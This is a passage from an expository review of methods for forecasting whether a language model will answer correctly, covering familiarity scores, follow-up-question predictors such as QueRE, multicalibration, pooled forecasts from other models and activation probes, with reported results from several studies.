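Their method resembles a game of charades:

1. A program extracts the names of concepts from the user's request, leaving out very common words.
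2. The model explains each concept in a short paragraph, and the program masks the concept's name wherever it appears.
3. The model reads the masked explanation and tries to name the concept. Because it might use a different name for the same thing, the program searches only for replies that contain the original name.
4. The probability of the likeliest such reply becomes the familiarity score. If the request contains several concepts, the program averages their scores, and each concept counts twice as much as the next rarest.

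If a model has learned what Skytrofa is, the name should be recoverable from its explanation, but it should be hard to recover from an invented one.

The researchers inferred each model's familiarity with the concepts from its behaviour. They compared this score with a stated one, obtained by asking the model whether it recognised the concepts. On 515 requests about 180 concepts, the inferred score had an AUROC of 0.92 or 0.93 for each of the four models. The stated score reached 0.81 for one model but only 0.51 to 0.64 for the other three.

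These were small models from 2023, so the result may not hold for current ones. The test was also easier than predicting wrong answers. The researchers had made up 74 of the 180 concepts, which automatically counted as unfamiliar. GPT-4 labelled the real ones by comparing the model's explanation with a reference. Luo and colleagues therefore show that their method detects concepts a model cannot explain, but a model can explain a concept well and still get a fact about it wrong.

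### Stated familiarity in current models

Stated familiarity predicts success much better in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026). Models try to name the author of a text. They also rate their familiarity with the writer from 0 to 3, and the ratings are averaged over two independent requests. About 90% of Claude Opus 5.5's correct attributions were for writers it rated 1.5 or higher, who wrote only 45% of the texts. These shares imply that its success rate was about 11 times as high for those writers as for the rest. For Argon, a Gemini model, the corresponding figures were 79% and 30%, which imply a ratio of about nine. Where a direct comparison was possible, the ratings also predicted success better than other measures of how visible a writer was.

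However, these ratings concern the true author, so a user can't use them to predict whether the model will identify an anonymous writer. The user could ask how familiar the model is with the author it names, but the model may wrongly name a famous person whom it knows well. One model's ratings also predicted another model's accuracy, so the ratings seem to measure largely how well known a writer is, which is useful but isn't necessarily self-knowledge.

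### A known name and an unknown fact

In *Popular but Wrong* (2025), Ni, Bi and colleagues asked six models about the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured familiarity from Wikipedia data. They did not have access to the training data, so they used the number of language editions covering an entity as a stand-in for its popularity. They also counted the articles that mention both the subject of the question and the model's answer.

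The popularity of the film, song or player was a fairly weak predictor of whether the models answered correctly. A cut-off on popularity correctly sorted 65% of their answers into right and wrong, while a cut-off on the number of shared articles sorted 79%. A model's training data may include a player's name thousands of times in reports of games but not often include the birthplace. Typically, only three articles mentioned both the player and the true birthplace when ChatGPT answered correctly, and only one did when it answered wrongly.

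The wrong answers can also be more popular than the right ones. The popularity figures below are medians for the questions that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) got wrong, and confidence is the average probability it gave to the tokens of its answer:

| | Film directors | Song performers | Players' birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94% | 72% | 35% |
| Mean confidence | 99% | 95% | 79% |
| Popularity of the true answer | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |
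| Popularity of the wrong answer given | 5 | 39 | 186 |

The pattern is strongest for birthplaces. ChatGPT kept naming the same large cities, so distinct answers made up only 13% of its errors. The other five models gave a city more popular than the true birthplace in 69% to 79% of their errors.

The evidence on films is much weaker. Wrong answers were more popular than the right ones 48% to 64% of the time, but this would happen about half the time even if popularity played no role. The wrong directors ChatGPT named were less well known than the right ones. Models therefore seem to fall back on popular answers mainly when they know little about the facts in question, which is also when Ni and colleagues find the lowest accuracy.

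Popularity is related to confidence too. Among ChatGPT's wrong answers about films and songs, confidence was higher when more articles mentioned the subject and the answer together, with partial rank correlations of 0.50 and 0.66. For birthplaces the correlation was only 0.04, perhaps because almost every count was close to zero. These correlations do not show that popularity causes the confidence.

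Even so, popularity can improve a forecast. Ni and colleagues trained one small neural network on the model's confidence alone, and another of the same design on confidence and the number of shared articles. Adding the number of shared articles raised AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877 and lowered the Brier score from 0.158 to 0.123. Fitting alone cannot explain this gain, because both networks were fitted.

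The model's own estimates of popularity helped less than the Wikipedia figures. They raised the share of correctly sorted answers from 77.1% to 79.0%, while the Wikipedia figures raised it to 83.7%. For ChatGPT's answers about films, the estimates lowered the share from 78.6% to 75.2%.

*Feedback Friction* (2025) finds no clear correlation between accuracy on a set of factual questions and how often the answer's words appear in training data. The paper then infers familiarity from the model's accuracy over 100 attempts at each question. This predicts performance better, but it is hardly an independent predictor, because it already measures performance.

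The familiarity of the surrounding text can also affect an answer. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025), Dies, Maynard and colleagues asked 21 open models whether true statements were correct, then asked again after presenting 100 statements about things that do not exist. Some of these came from well-known fiction, such as one about the location of Bikini Bottom, and others used newly invented names. The researchers set familiarity by how they built the statements and checked it against token probabilities. After the fictional statements, the models typically stopped accepting 27% of the true statements about cities that they had accepted before, compared with 51% to 53% after the invented ones. The study did not vary familiarity with the question itself, so it is only indirect evidence that familiarity predicts success.

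### Recognition features inside the model

A model's internal activations help explain why recognising a name can lead to a confident error. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) uses sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, to find features that indicate whether a model recognises an entity such as an athlete or a film. Changing these features could make the model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent details about unknown ones that it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The features came from a model without chat training but also controlled refusals in the chat version, so chat training had apparently reused an existing mechanism.

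Anthropic's 2025 circuit study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describes such a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline a question are active by default, and features for known entities suppress them. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous one on image recognition that he did not write. Presumably his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, but the model had not learned which papers he wrote.

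*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) gives further evidence that familiarity affects whether a model answers. Weakening a single familiarity direction in Gemma-4-12B raised refusals on well-known entities from 24% to 100%, and strengthening it lowered refusals on unknown ones from 73% to zero. Activation probes trained to read familiarity could tell real names from invented ones in every model family. They tracked the popularity of the real names much less consistently, with average rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.57 in models adapted to Polish and at most 0.11 in Gemma-4 and Qwen3. Detectors applied after the answer predicted errors better on average than signals available beforehand, as one would expect if recognising the name is only the first step towards a correct answer.

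### One question through the mechanism

Suppose a user asks where a well-known basketball player was born, and the true answer is a small town. The player's name activates the known-entity features, which suppress the refusal. The training data contains many reports of the player's games but almost nothing about the town, so the model has little basis for the correct answer. The name appears far more often alongside a large city where the player spent several seasons, so the model gives that city as the birthplace, with no sign that the answer is a guess.

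Before answering, the model might rate its familiarity at 9, the difficulty at 2 and the effort at 2. The familiarity rating is accurate, because the model does know the player. But the regression with invented weights from the log-reading example would turn these ratings into a 96% chance of success:

$$z = 1.6 - 0.4 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 9 - 0.15 \times 2 = 3.2$$

A regression fitted to birthplace questions might give familiarity less weight, but it still could not separate this player from an equally famous one whose birthplace the model gets right if both had the same ratings. The user would need to ask about the link between the player and the birthplace, such as how often the two appear together in the model's training data. Ni and colleagues collected something close to this, the models' own popularity estimates, which helped only slightly.

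### How much support each rating has

There is direct evidence, at least in economics, that difficulty ratings flag the hardest tasks. There is little evidence that they distinguish easy tasks from moderately hard ones, or that they reflect a model's own weaknesses rather than difficulties that models share. Effort ratings have broader support, since they still relate to correctness after researchers control for another model's difficulty ratings.

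There is direct evidence that a model's stated familiarity with the correct answer predicts its performance in authorship attribution. Familiarity with the topic of a coding task, as in the log-reading example, is only a plausible predictor. Evidence from Wikipedia counts and internal features makes it more plausible that familiarity matters, but neither is a self-report.

Akimitsu, Li and colleagues, and Ezra and colleagues also did not test whether difficulty ratings improve on a forecast fitted to the same outcomes, which is the comparison that matters most for a user who already has an overall forecast.

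## Statistical predictors fitted to a model's answers about itself

Predictors fitted to many of a model's answers about itself often rank its successes above its failures much better than a single confidence score does. However, some of the largest gains come from a method whose questions are mostly unrelated to the task, and only a few experiments include a fitted overall forecast for comparison.

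### From answers to a probability

A user needs tasks with known outcomes and the model's answers to the same questions about each task, asked at the same stage of the work. The user must convert each answer to a number, either the rating the model writes or the probability it gives to "yes". If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.75 for "yes". The user then fits a logistic regression to some of the tasks and tests it on the rest.

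The regression usually includes a penalty on large weights. This matters when questions overlap, because many different sets of weights then fit the training tasks almost equally well, and those with very large weights tend to predict poorly on new tasks.

Suppose a user has collected three ratings from 1 to 10 for each task, and the regression gives these invented weights:

$$\text{log-odds of success} = 1 - 0.4 \times \text{effort} + 0.3 \times \text{ability} + 0.1 \times \text{confidence}$$

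The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. The model rates its confidence at 9 on two tasks. On the first, it rates effort at 3 and ability at 9, so the log-odds are 1 − 1.2 + 2.7 + 0.9 = 3.4 and the probability is 97%. On the second, it rates effort at 9 and ability at 6, so the log-odds are 1 − 3.6 + 1.8 + 0.9 = 0.1 and the probability is 52%.

Recalibrating the confidence rating cannot separate these two kinds of task, because both have a rating of 9. If they are equally common, recalibration gives both a probability of 75%. If the regression's probabilities are right, using them instead lowers the Brier score by 0.049, entirely through better resolution. Bhattacharyya and colleagues combined real ratings of effort, ability and confidence in the experiment described earlier.

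Recalibration keeps the order of the scores, so a raw confidence score with an AUROC above 0.5 is a fair baseline for ranking. If a regression on 50 answers has a higher AUROC, recalibrating the confidence score would not have closed the gap. But the regression may have done better simply because it used more answers.

### Fifty follow-up questions

Sam and colleagues' predictor, QueRE, uses the model's probability of answering "yes" to each of about 50 follow-up questions. A program shows the model the task and its original answer again with each question, and all the questions can run in parallel. The researchers wrote nine of the questions and had a GPT-4 model write 40 more.

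The predictor's two confidence scores are the probability that the model says "yes" when asked beforehand whether it will answer correctly, and the probability that it says "yes" when asked afterwards whether it thinks its answer is correct. On multiple-choice questions, the predictor also gets the probability of each option. A logistic regression combines all these numbers and is fitted on up to 5,000 labelled examples for the smaller models and 1,000 for the largest Llama model and the GPT models.

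The table gives the AUROCs for some of the models and benchmarks. Natural Questions contains real Google searches, SQuAD contains questions about Wikipedia passages, and WinoGrande tests common sense by asking what a word in a sentence refers to.

| Benchmark and model | Confidence before answering | Confidence after answering | QueRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
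| CodeContests (programming), GPT-4o-mini | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Natural Questions, Llama 3 8B | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Natural Questions, Llama 3 70B | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| SQuAD, Llama 3 70B | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| SQuAD, GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| WinoGrande, Llama 3 70B | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

On school mathematics, GPT-4o-mini's confidence scores, given before or after answering, hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, while QueRE separated them fairly well. QueRE also greatly improved prediction for the Llama models on both sets of open-ended questions. But for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, QueRE and the confidence score given after answering both reached 0.678. Measuring how far ten sampled answers agreed did slightly better, at 0.696, though with 1,000 test questions a difference this small could be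 due to chance.

The size of the training set can't explain why Llama gained so much more than GPT on Natural Questions, because Llama 3 70B also had only 1,000 training examples. The scoring may be the reason. A SQuAD answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the reference, and a Natural Questions answer must match one on a list of accepted answers. If Llama often gives a right answer in the wrong form, the predictor can improve by learning to recognise badly formed answers, which is easier than recognising false ones. Sam and colleagues did not test this explanation.

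Most of the benefit comes from the first few questions. For Llama 3 8B on SQuAD, five to ten follow-up questions gave an AUROC of around 0.9 and took about 0.17 seconds per example, while the full set gave 0.95 and took 0.89 seconds. Replacing the logistic regression with a small neural network made little difference on most benchmarks.

If a provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, a user can ask each question several times and record the share of "yes" replies. Sam and colleagues prove that the fitted weights still approach the best ones, with an error of the order of

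$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{\sqrt{n}}{k}$$

for n labelled tasks and k samples of each answer. The first term is the usual error from having a limited number of labels. The second comes from the noise in the sampled answers, so k has to grow faster than √n for the error to vanish.

In a test with GPT-3.5 on HaluEval, a benchmark about hallucinated answers, estimating the probabilities by sampling instead of getting them from the provider lowered QueRE's AUROC by less than two points. However, the AUROC had little room to fall, because it was only 0.59 even with the provider's probabilities, and chance is 0.5. Sampling also requires more replies from the model. Fifty questions with ten samples each add 500 replies per task.

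### Self-description or response patterns

QueRE is weaker evidence for narrow self-reports than its results suggest. Eight of the nine questions the researchers wrote are variations on a confidence question, such as "Are you sure?" and "Would you change your answer?" Most of the other 40 are about the model in general, such as "Are you capable of generating poetry?" and "Do you use encryption to secure data?" None of the questions asks how hard the task was, how familiar the topic was or how much effort the answer took.

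A truthful answer to the question about poetry is the same for every task, so it can't help predict which tasks the model will fail. The probability of "yes" can still vary, because it depends on the text before it, including the task and the model's answer to that task. A long or confused answer might shift the probability slightly, and a regression can learn which shifts correlate with failure.

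Sam and colleagues tested this idea by replacing the follow-up questions with unrelated sentences, such as a description of rain on a window. For Llama 3 8B on SQuAD, Natural Questions and HaluEval, the unrelated sentences also produced features that helped predict success, though the follow-up questions usually worked better. The content of the questions therefore seems to matter, but part of QueRE's performance does not depend on the model describing itself. In that respect, QueRE resembles a crude activation probe, which also detects patterns in how the model has processed the task.

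The researchers also had a model write one set of deliberately diverse questions and another of near-duplicates. The diverse set did not consistently give better predictions, as it should have if each question drew out a different piece of self-knowledge.

Another of their experiments shows how much the "yes" probabilities reveal besides correctness. They used a linear classifier to distinguish versions of the same Llama model running at 16-bit and 32-bit numerical precision by their follow-up answers on SQuAD. It reached an AUROC of 0.99 for the 3B model and 0.97 for the 8B model. Changing the precision normally has little effect on what a model can do, so the classifier must have relied on small differences in the model's response patterns.

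Three explanations are therefore possible for why QueRE beats a single confidence score. The regression may average out noise across several versions of the confidence question, it may exploit response patterns, or the model may give informative answers about itself. Sam and colleagues varied the number of questions by drawing random subsets, which does not separate these explanations. Fitting a regression to the confidence questions alone would measure how much the averaging contributes. A user who only needs a forecast may not care which explanation is right, at least until the model or the task changes.

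### Hedging words in the model's reasoning

When a model reasons before it states its confidence, a predictor can also use the text of that reasoning. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) mainly compared the confidence of 20 models with one another, but they also fitted a simple predictor to this text. They chose one model with typical accuracy and confidence for each of six benchmarks, except for one benchmark where they used two. They asked each model 20 times per question whether it could answer it, and used the share of "yes" replies as its confidence.

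Their predictor is a logistic regression on 21 simple features of the reasoning. It counts hedging words such as "maybe", self-corrections such as "wait", and words associated with errors, such as "stuck" and "guess". It also uses the number of sentences and digits. Nineteen more features describe the question, including its length and reading level. A separate version uses the text of the model's answer instead of its reasoning about confidence. The AUROCs for predicting correct answers were:

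| Benchmark and model | Share of "yes" replies | Question features | Question and confidence reasoning | Question and answer text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench (law), Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.474 | 0.662 | 0.788 | 0.766 |
| MATH (mathematics), GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.634 | 0.703 | 0.756 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects), GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.635 | 0.706 | 0.657 |
| SciCode (scientific code), Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.543 | 0.539 | 0.858 |
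| Omni-MATH (olympiad problems), Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.564 | 0.619 | 0.754 |
| SQuAD without the passages, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.536 | 0.657 | 0.582 |
| SQuAD without the passages, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.502 | 0.683 | 0.579 |

The predictor that used the confidence reasoning beat the model's own yes-or-no judgments in four of the seven rows. Moran and Whiting conclude that the reasoning contains information that the final judgment leaves out. The law, mathematics and MMLU-Pro results need some caution because the question features alone matched or beat the model's judgments there. LegalBench also mixes many kinds of legal task, so a predictor can do well on it by recognising the kinds that the model usually fails, as in the earlier example of mixed tasks.

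The difference between the second and third columns of numbers is a better measure of what the reasoning adds. It is 0.05 to 0.18 in six of the rows and slightly negative for scientific code, so the reasoning text usually helps a predictor that already has simple facts about the question. It is unknown whether the text would also improve on a predictor fitted to the model's own judgments, because none of the reported regressions includes those judgments.

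When Moran and Whiting fitted one regression to the question, the reasoning and the answer together, the length of the confidence reasoning had the largest weight. On every benchmark, longer reasoning was associated with failure. A user can measure this length without asking more questions, but needs labelled outcomes to learn how much weight to give it.

### Recalibrating within groups

A user can also keep the overall forecast and correct it separately for different kinds of task. *Multicalibration* means calibration both on average and within each of several groups, which may overlap. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) propose grouping prompts by a language model's answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a prompt is ambiguous or requires at least high-school knowledge.

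Suppose a model gives itself a 90% chance of success on each of 200 tasks. It calls 80 of them ambiguous and succeeds on 48 of these (60%). It succeeds on 114 of the other 120 (95%). Ordinary recalibration changes all 200 forecasts to 81%, the overall success rate. Multicalibration changes them to 60% for the ambiguous tasks and 95% for the others. Multicalibration can therefore raise AUROC, because it separates tasks that recalibration leaves tied.

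When groups overlap, an algorithm makes these corrections one at a time. It finds the combination of group and forecast level with the largest squared gap between forecast and success rate, weighted by the combination's share of the tasks, then shifts those forecasts and searches again. Some combinations contain only a few tasks, so their success rates are mostly noise. In Detommaso and colleagues' main experiment, the basic algorithm had a worse Brier score than a simple recalibration curve on all six benchmarks. Their improved version corrects larger sets of tasks at once and stops when its error on separate data no longer falls.

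The experiments don't really test narrow self-reports. For the main results, the researchers grouped the questions by text similarity. When they used a model's own labels, the labels were topics, such as law or medicine, rather than judgments of ambiguity or required knowledge.

Most of the improvement also came from ordinary recalibration, which fits one curve to the raw forecasts. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, this lowered the average Brier score for four models from 0.305 to 0.228. The best method that used groups lowered it to 0.224, so the single curve achieved about 95% of the total improvement. With topic labels from the model, the average squared calibration error across 16 MMLU topics fell from 0.091 to 0.027 with one curve and to 0.023 with the improved multicalibration method.

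### Experiments with a fitted baseline

A more recent experiment comes closer to separating the effect of the questions from the effect of the fitting. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, studied answers by Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. A language model read the reasoning behind each answer and answered diagnostic questions, such as whether the reasoning expresses uncertainty, revises an earlier claim or checks a step independently. Its answers to these questions defined the groups for multicalibration.

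In the researchers' example from questions about computer security, answers with a corrected confidence of 70% to 80% had a mean confidence of 76% and an accuracy of 75%, so the forecasts looked well calibrated. But accuracy was only 50% when the reasoning had considered several plausible answers and 91% when it had not, although mean confidence was almost the same in both groups. Both groups are small. The first has about 34 answers, judging from the percentages, and the second has 53.

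The Brier scores on new questions show the same effect on a larger scale. The table's recalibrated score replaces each initial confidence score with the success rate for scores in the same range, without using groups.

| Benchmark | Initial score | Recalibrated score | Reasoning questions added | Reasoning questions and topics added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.233 | 0.137 | 0.113 | 0.112 |
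| MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.184 | 0.141 | 0.139 |
| TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.209 | 0.164 | 0.163 |
| PopQA (facts about entities) | 0.382 | 0.148 | 0.125 | 0.109 |

Recalibration alone accounts for 65% to 91% of the improvement from the first column of scores to the third. The questions about the reasoning account for the rest, a substantial gain of 0.023 to 0.045. Because recalibration has already removed most of the calibration error, much of this gain probably comes from distinguishing answers that had similar confidence scores.

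Fedorova and colleagues show that narrower questions can improve on a fitted confidence score. But any reader of the written text could answer their questions about it, so the model doesn't need to know anything about itself that an observer lacks. The experiment does not show whether ratings of effort or familiarity would have the same effect.

Fitting a predictor can also improve a forecast without asking the model narrower questions. In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) gave a predictor the model's overall confidence in its answer and the model's record on the 20 most similar questions in a labelled set. Across three GPT-4.1 models and four benchmarks, the predictor's AUROC was on average only 0.015 higher than that of the confidence score alone. When they added measures of agreement among 20 more sampled answers,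 the predictor's AUROC was on average about 0.03 higher than that of confidence or agreement, whichever was better.

The simplest baseline fits a single number, called a temperature, which moves all the confidence scores towards 50% or away from it. On three of the four benchmarks, this correction gave the full GPT-4.1 model a lower expected calibration error than the predictor with similar questions did. The exception was SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, where the error was 0.183 with the temperature correction and 0.088 with the predictor. A temperature can't move a forecast from above 50% to below it, so it can't fully correct a model that is confident but usually wrong. Platt scaling can move forecasts across 50% because it has a second parameter that shifts every forecast.

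Sam and colleagues compare QueRE's expected calibration error with that of the answer probabilities, but not with that of a recalibrated confidence score. They also give successes and failures equal total weight in training. When failures are rare, this pulls the predicted probabilities towards 50% without distorting their ranking. A user would need to correct these probabilities before treating them as success rates.

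A fairer test of the questions would also give both regressions the same number of answers. One could use answers to 50 rewordings of the overall question, and the other could use 50 answers to narrower questions, with both fitted to the same labelled tasks. If they predicted failures equally well, the user would gain nothing from asking about difficulty or effort.

### Labelled tasks

Fitted predictors need many more labels than recalibration does because they have more parameters. Temperature scaling fits one parameter and Platt scaling fits two, while QueRE fits about 50 weights. Dawes's rule requires about 1,000 examples for that many weights, which is the number Sam and colleagues used for their largest models. Kaddour and colleagues tested each coding agent on 100 software repairs, which would be far too few to fit QueRE.

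The number of failures also matters. If a model succeeds on 95% of its tasks, 1,000 labelled tasks contain only 50 failures, or about one for each follow-up question. Collecting more labels can be slow when tests can't check the answers automatically. If an expert needs ten minutes to check each answer, 1,000 labels take about 167 hours.

A second language model can supply the labels more cheaply, as GPT-4o did for QueRE on mathematics and programming, but the predictor then learns to forecast that model's judgments, including its mistakes. Fedorova and colleagues suggest using such labels with caution. Mbacke and colleagues argue that labels usually require no extra work, because a team should test a model on representative tasks before using it anyway. That is reasonable for a stable product with many similar requests, but less so for a new kind of task, where a forecast may be most useful.

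### New tasks and new models

A predictor fitted to one kind of task may not work on another. Sam and colleagues trained QueRE on one benchmark or size of Llama 3 and tested it on another. The table compares its AUROCs with those of a predictor trained for the new setting and those of the model's confidence after answering, which needs no training.

| Trained on | Tested on | Transferred QueRE | QueRE trained for the test setting | Confidence after answering |
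|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, 70B | Natural Questions, 70B | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Natural Questions, 70B | SQuAD, 70B | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| SQuAD, 3B | SQuAD, 8B | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| SQuAD, 8B | SQuAD, 70B | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

QueRE still ranked answers better than confidence did in every case, but its lead shrank by between a third and nine tenths. In the second row, the 1,000 labels from Natural Questions gave almost no benefit on SQuAD. Both benchmarks consist of short factual questions, so switching between them is a mild change compared with moving from trivia to software repair.

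Moran and Whiting tested larger changes between training and test data. Their predictor based on confidence reasoning had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.77 on the benchmark that supplied its training data. It kept some of its predictive value when trained on one of the two mathematics benchmarks and tested on the other, with AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.68. Training on SQuAD and testing on LegalBench gave 0.67, but the reverse gave only 0.51. Every other combination performed close to chance. Hedging and length evidently mean different things when a model calculates and when it recalls a fact.

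Fedorova and colleagues are more optimistic, reporting that predictors based on the same diagnostic questions transferred well across their four benchmarks, although each did best on its own benchmark. Signs of uncertainty in the reasoning may predict failure more consistently than topic labels do, because a model's success rate on a topic can differ greatly between an exam and everyday requests.

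A change of model poses a similar problem. Even a change in numerical precision can detectably alter a model's follow-up answers, so a provider's update could change a predictor's inputs without the user knowing. The forecasts won't necessarily get worse. In one of Sam and colleagues' tests, adding a short instruction to be helpful and cautious left GPT-4o-mini's follow-up answers almost unchanged. But a user can't tell in advance which updates matter, so the predictor needs checking on newly labelled tasks after each one. These predictors were also fitted to models well behind the current frontier, so the published weights and gains may not apply to newer models.

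How well a predictor works on a new model should depend on what it has learned. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own correctness and each other's. Neither model had an advantage in predicting its own. When they saw only the questions, the two models predicted Qwen's correctness about equally well, and the same was true for Llama's. A predictor that has mainly learned which questions are hard could therefore remain useful after a change of model, while one that relies on a particular model's response patterns would probably need new labels.

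## Predictors that do not ask the model: other models, question text and internal activations

A model's forecast of its own success seems to reflect mostly which questions are hard for language models in general. Other models can usually provide that information just as well, and so can some predictors that don't use a forecast. A model may also have information about its own success that other models lack. The best evidence for this comes from internal activations on factual questions, and the effect is small.

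*Model-specific self-knowledge*, or privileged access, is information a model has about its own success that an equally informed outside observer lacks. Suppose the model in the log-reading example forecasts a 30% chance of passing the tests, and a different model that has read the same task also gives the first model a 30% chance. The forecast may be accurate, but it isn't evidence of self-knowledge. Either model could help a user find hard tasks, but choosing between the models requires knowing where their strengths differ, which forecasts based only on difficulty the models share can't show.

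### What the forecasts of 20 models have in common

The hedging-word predictor from the previous section was a side result of a larger experiment. Moran and Whiting asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks. Each model replied yes or no, once per question, before attempting it.

Models differ in how readily they say yes, which hides how much they agree. Suppose two models rank ten questions by difficulty in the same order, but one says yes to the easiest eight and the other to the easiest four. The ordinary correlation between their replies is only 0.41. Moran and Whiting therefore use the tetrachoric correlation. It assumes that a model says yes when a hidden, continuous signal exceeds a threshold, and estimates the correlation between the two models' signals, which would be 1 in this example.

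They then looked for common factors in these correlations. On SQuAD without the Wikipedia passages, a single factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence. One factor also dominated on MMLU-Pro and LegalBench, though less strongly. Models largely agree on which factual questions are hard, and differ mainly in how hard a question must be before they say no. Mathematics and code showed no such pattern, and their data violated the method's assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

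This shared sense of difficulty is only a rough guide to actual difficulty. On SQuAD, a question's position on the main confidence factor correlated at 0.59 with its position on the main performance factor. The correlation fell to 0.23 when the researchers dropped questions on which more than 90% or fewer than 10% of the models had said yes or had succeeded. On Omni-MATH it fell from 0.43 to 0.08. Removing extreme cases lowers almost any correlation, so these drops somewhat exaggerate the problem. But the models' forecasts clearly work best on questions that nearly all of them can answer or nearly all fail.

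### Comparing two models on one question

Even with a shared factor, models could still have some self-knowledge. To look for it, Moran and Whiting measured *pairwise calibration*, which is whether the more confident of two models is also more successful.

Suppose model A predicts that it can name a basketball player's birthplace, and model B predicts that it can't. If only A answers correctly, the difference in confidence matches the difference in performance. If only B answers correctly, the two differences have opposite signs. If both are right or both are wrong, the question gives no evidence about which model predicts its own performance better. Kendall's τ-b, a rank correlation, measures how well the differences in confidence agree with the differences in performance across all the questions. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relation.

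Pairwise calibration averaged 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH across all pairs of models. For comparison, the researchers shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping each forecast with its own result. Each model's forecasts still predicted its results exactly as well, but no longer shared any question difficulty with another model's forecasts. Pairwise calibration was higher in the shuffled data than in the real data, except on MATH. Most of what makes the real forecasts predictive must therefore be common to both models, so it cancels out when they are compared.

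The weak relation that remained seems to come from differences in overall ability. A model that always answers no and always fails would look well calibrated beside a competent model that answers yes, even though its answer doesn't depend on the question. When Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar accuracy, the relation disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

The exception on MATH has a different explanation. The relation was concentrated in pairs of one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model, where the median τ was 0.129. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it in their hidden text and then reported the result. Moran and Whiting treat this as a confound because they want to measure what a model knows about its ability without solving the problem.

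### Pooled forecasts from other models

Moran and Whiting also averaged the yes-or-no forecasts of all the models and used this pooled forecast to predict whether one of them would succeed. They compared it with that model's own forecast, averaged over 20 requests. The pooled forecast had the higher AUROC in six of seven cases, by 0.02 to 0.13, and the two were practically equal in the seventh. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, for example, the pooled forecast had an AUROC of 0.750, compared with 0.622 for the model's own.

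This is not quite a fair test of self-knowledge. Twenty replies from one model tend to repeat the same misjudgements, while the errors of different models partly cancel out. The pool also included models much stronger than Claude 3 Haiku and, apparently, the target model's own forecasts. A model could therefore have some self-knowledge and still forecast less accurately than the pool. Comparing a regression on the pooled forecast alone with one that also includes the model's own forecast would show whether the model's forecast improves the prediction.

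The experiment also tested only overall yes-or-no judgments, not reports of effort, familiarity or ability. A single yes-or-no reply can't distinguish a 55% chance from a 95% chance. Two models might also agree on which questions are hard, yet accurately report different levels of familiarity with each topic.

Newer models show much the same pattern when they forecast their accuracy by subject. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested six small and mid-sized models and three frontier ones, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the last three both with and without reasoning. One of their nine evaluations measures accuracy in different subjects. The correlations between forecasts and actual accuracy across subjects were:

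| Source of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the subject | 0.06 |
| The model, after seeing the actual questions | 0.43 |
| The model, asked about "capable AI agents in general" after seeing the questions | 0.40 |
| Other models' forecasts about themselves, averaged | 0.62 |
| Other models' actual accuracy, averaged | 0.83 |

Asking the model about itself was hardly better than asking it about AI agents in general. But self-knowledge could have added very little here, because Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation between subjects was specific to one model. Single questions are a better test of self-knowledge, since models that do badly in the same subjects can still fail on different questions within them.

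### What a probe reads before the model answers

An activation probe predicts success without asking the model anything. It uses the activations, the long list of numbers that each of the model's layers produces for every token of the question. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) build one as follows:

1. The model attempts each training problem, and the researchers record whether it succeeds.
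2. The model processes the problem again, and the researchers save its activations at the end of the prompt, where fixed markers close the user's turn and open the model's. The model has not yet written any of its answer.
3. They fit a logistic regression that predicts success from the activations. They try different layers and positions near the end of the prompt, and keep the combination that works best on separate validation problems.
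4. They test that probe once on new problems.

The user therefore needs labelled outcomes and access to the model's internals, and providers of proprietary models do not normally give that access. QueRE fits a regression to the model's answers to follow-up questions, so it does not need the internals.

A probe could succeed simply by recognising the type of problem. Lugoloobi and colleagues therefore fitted two baselines to the text alone. One uses the number of words in the question. The other, called TF-IDF, uses the words themselves and gives more weight to those that are rare in the dataset. Some of the AUROCs were:

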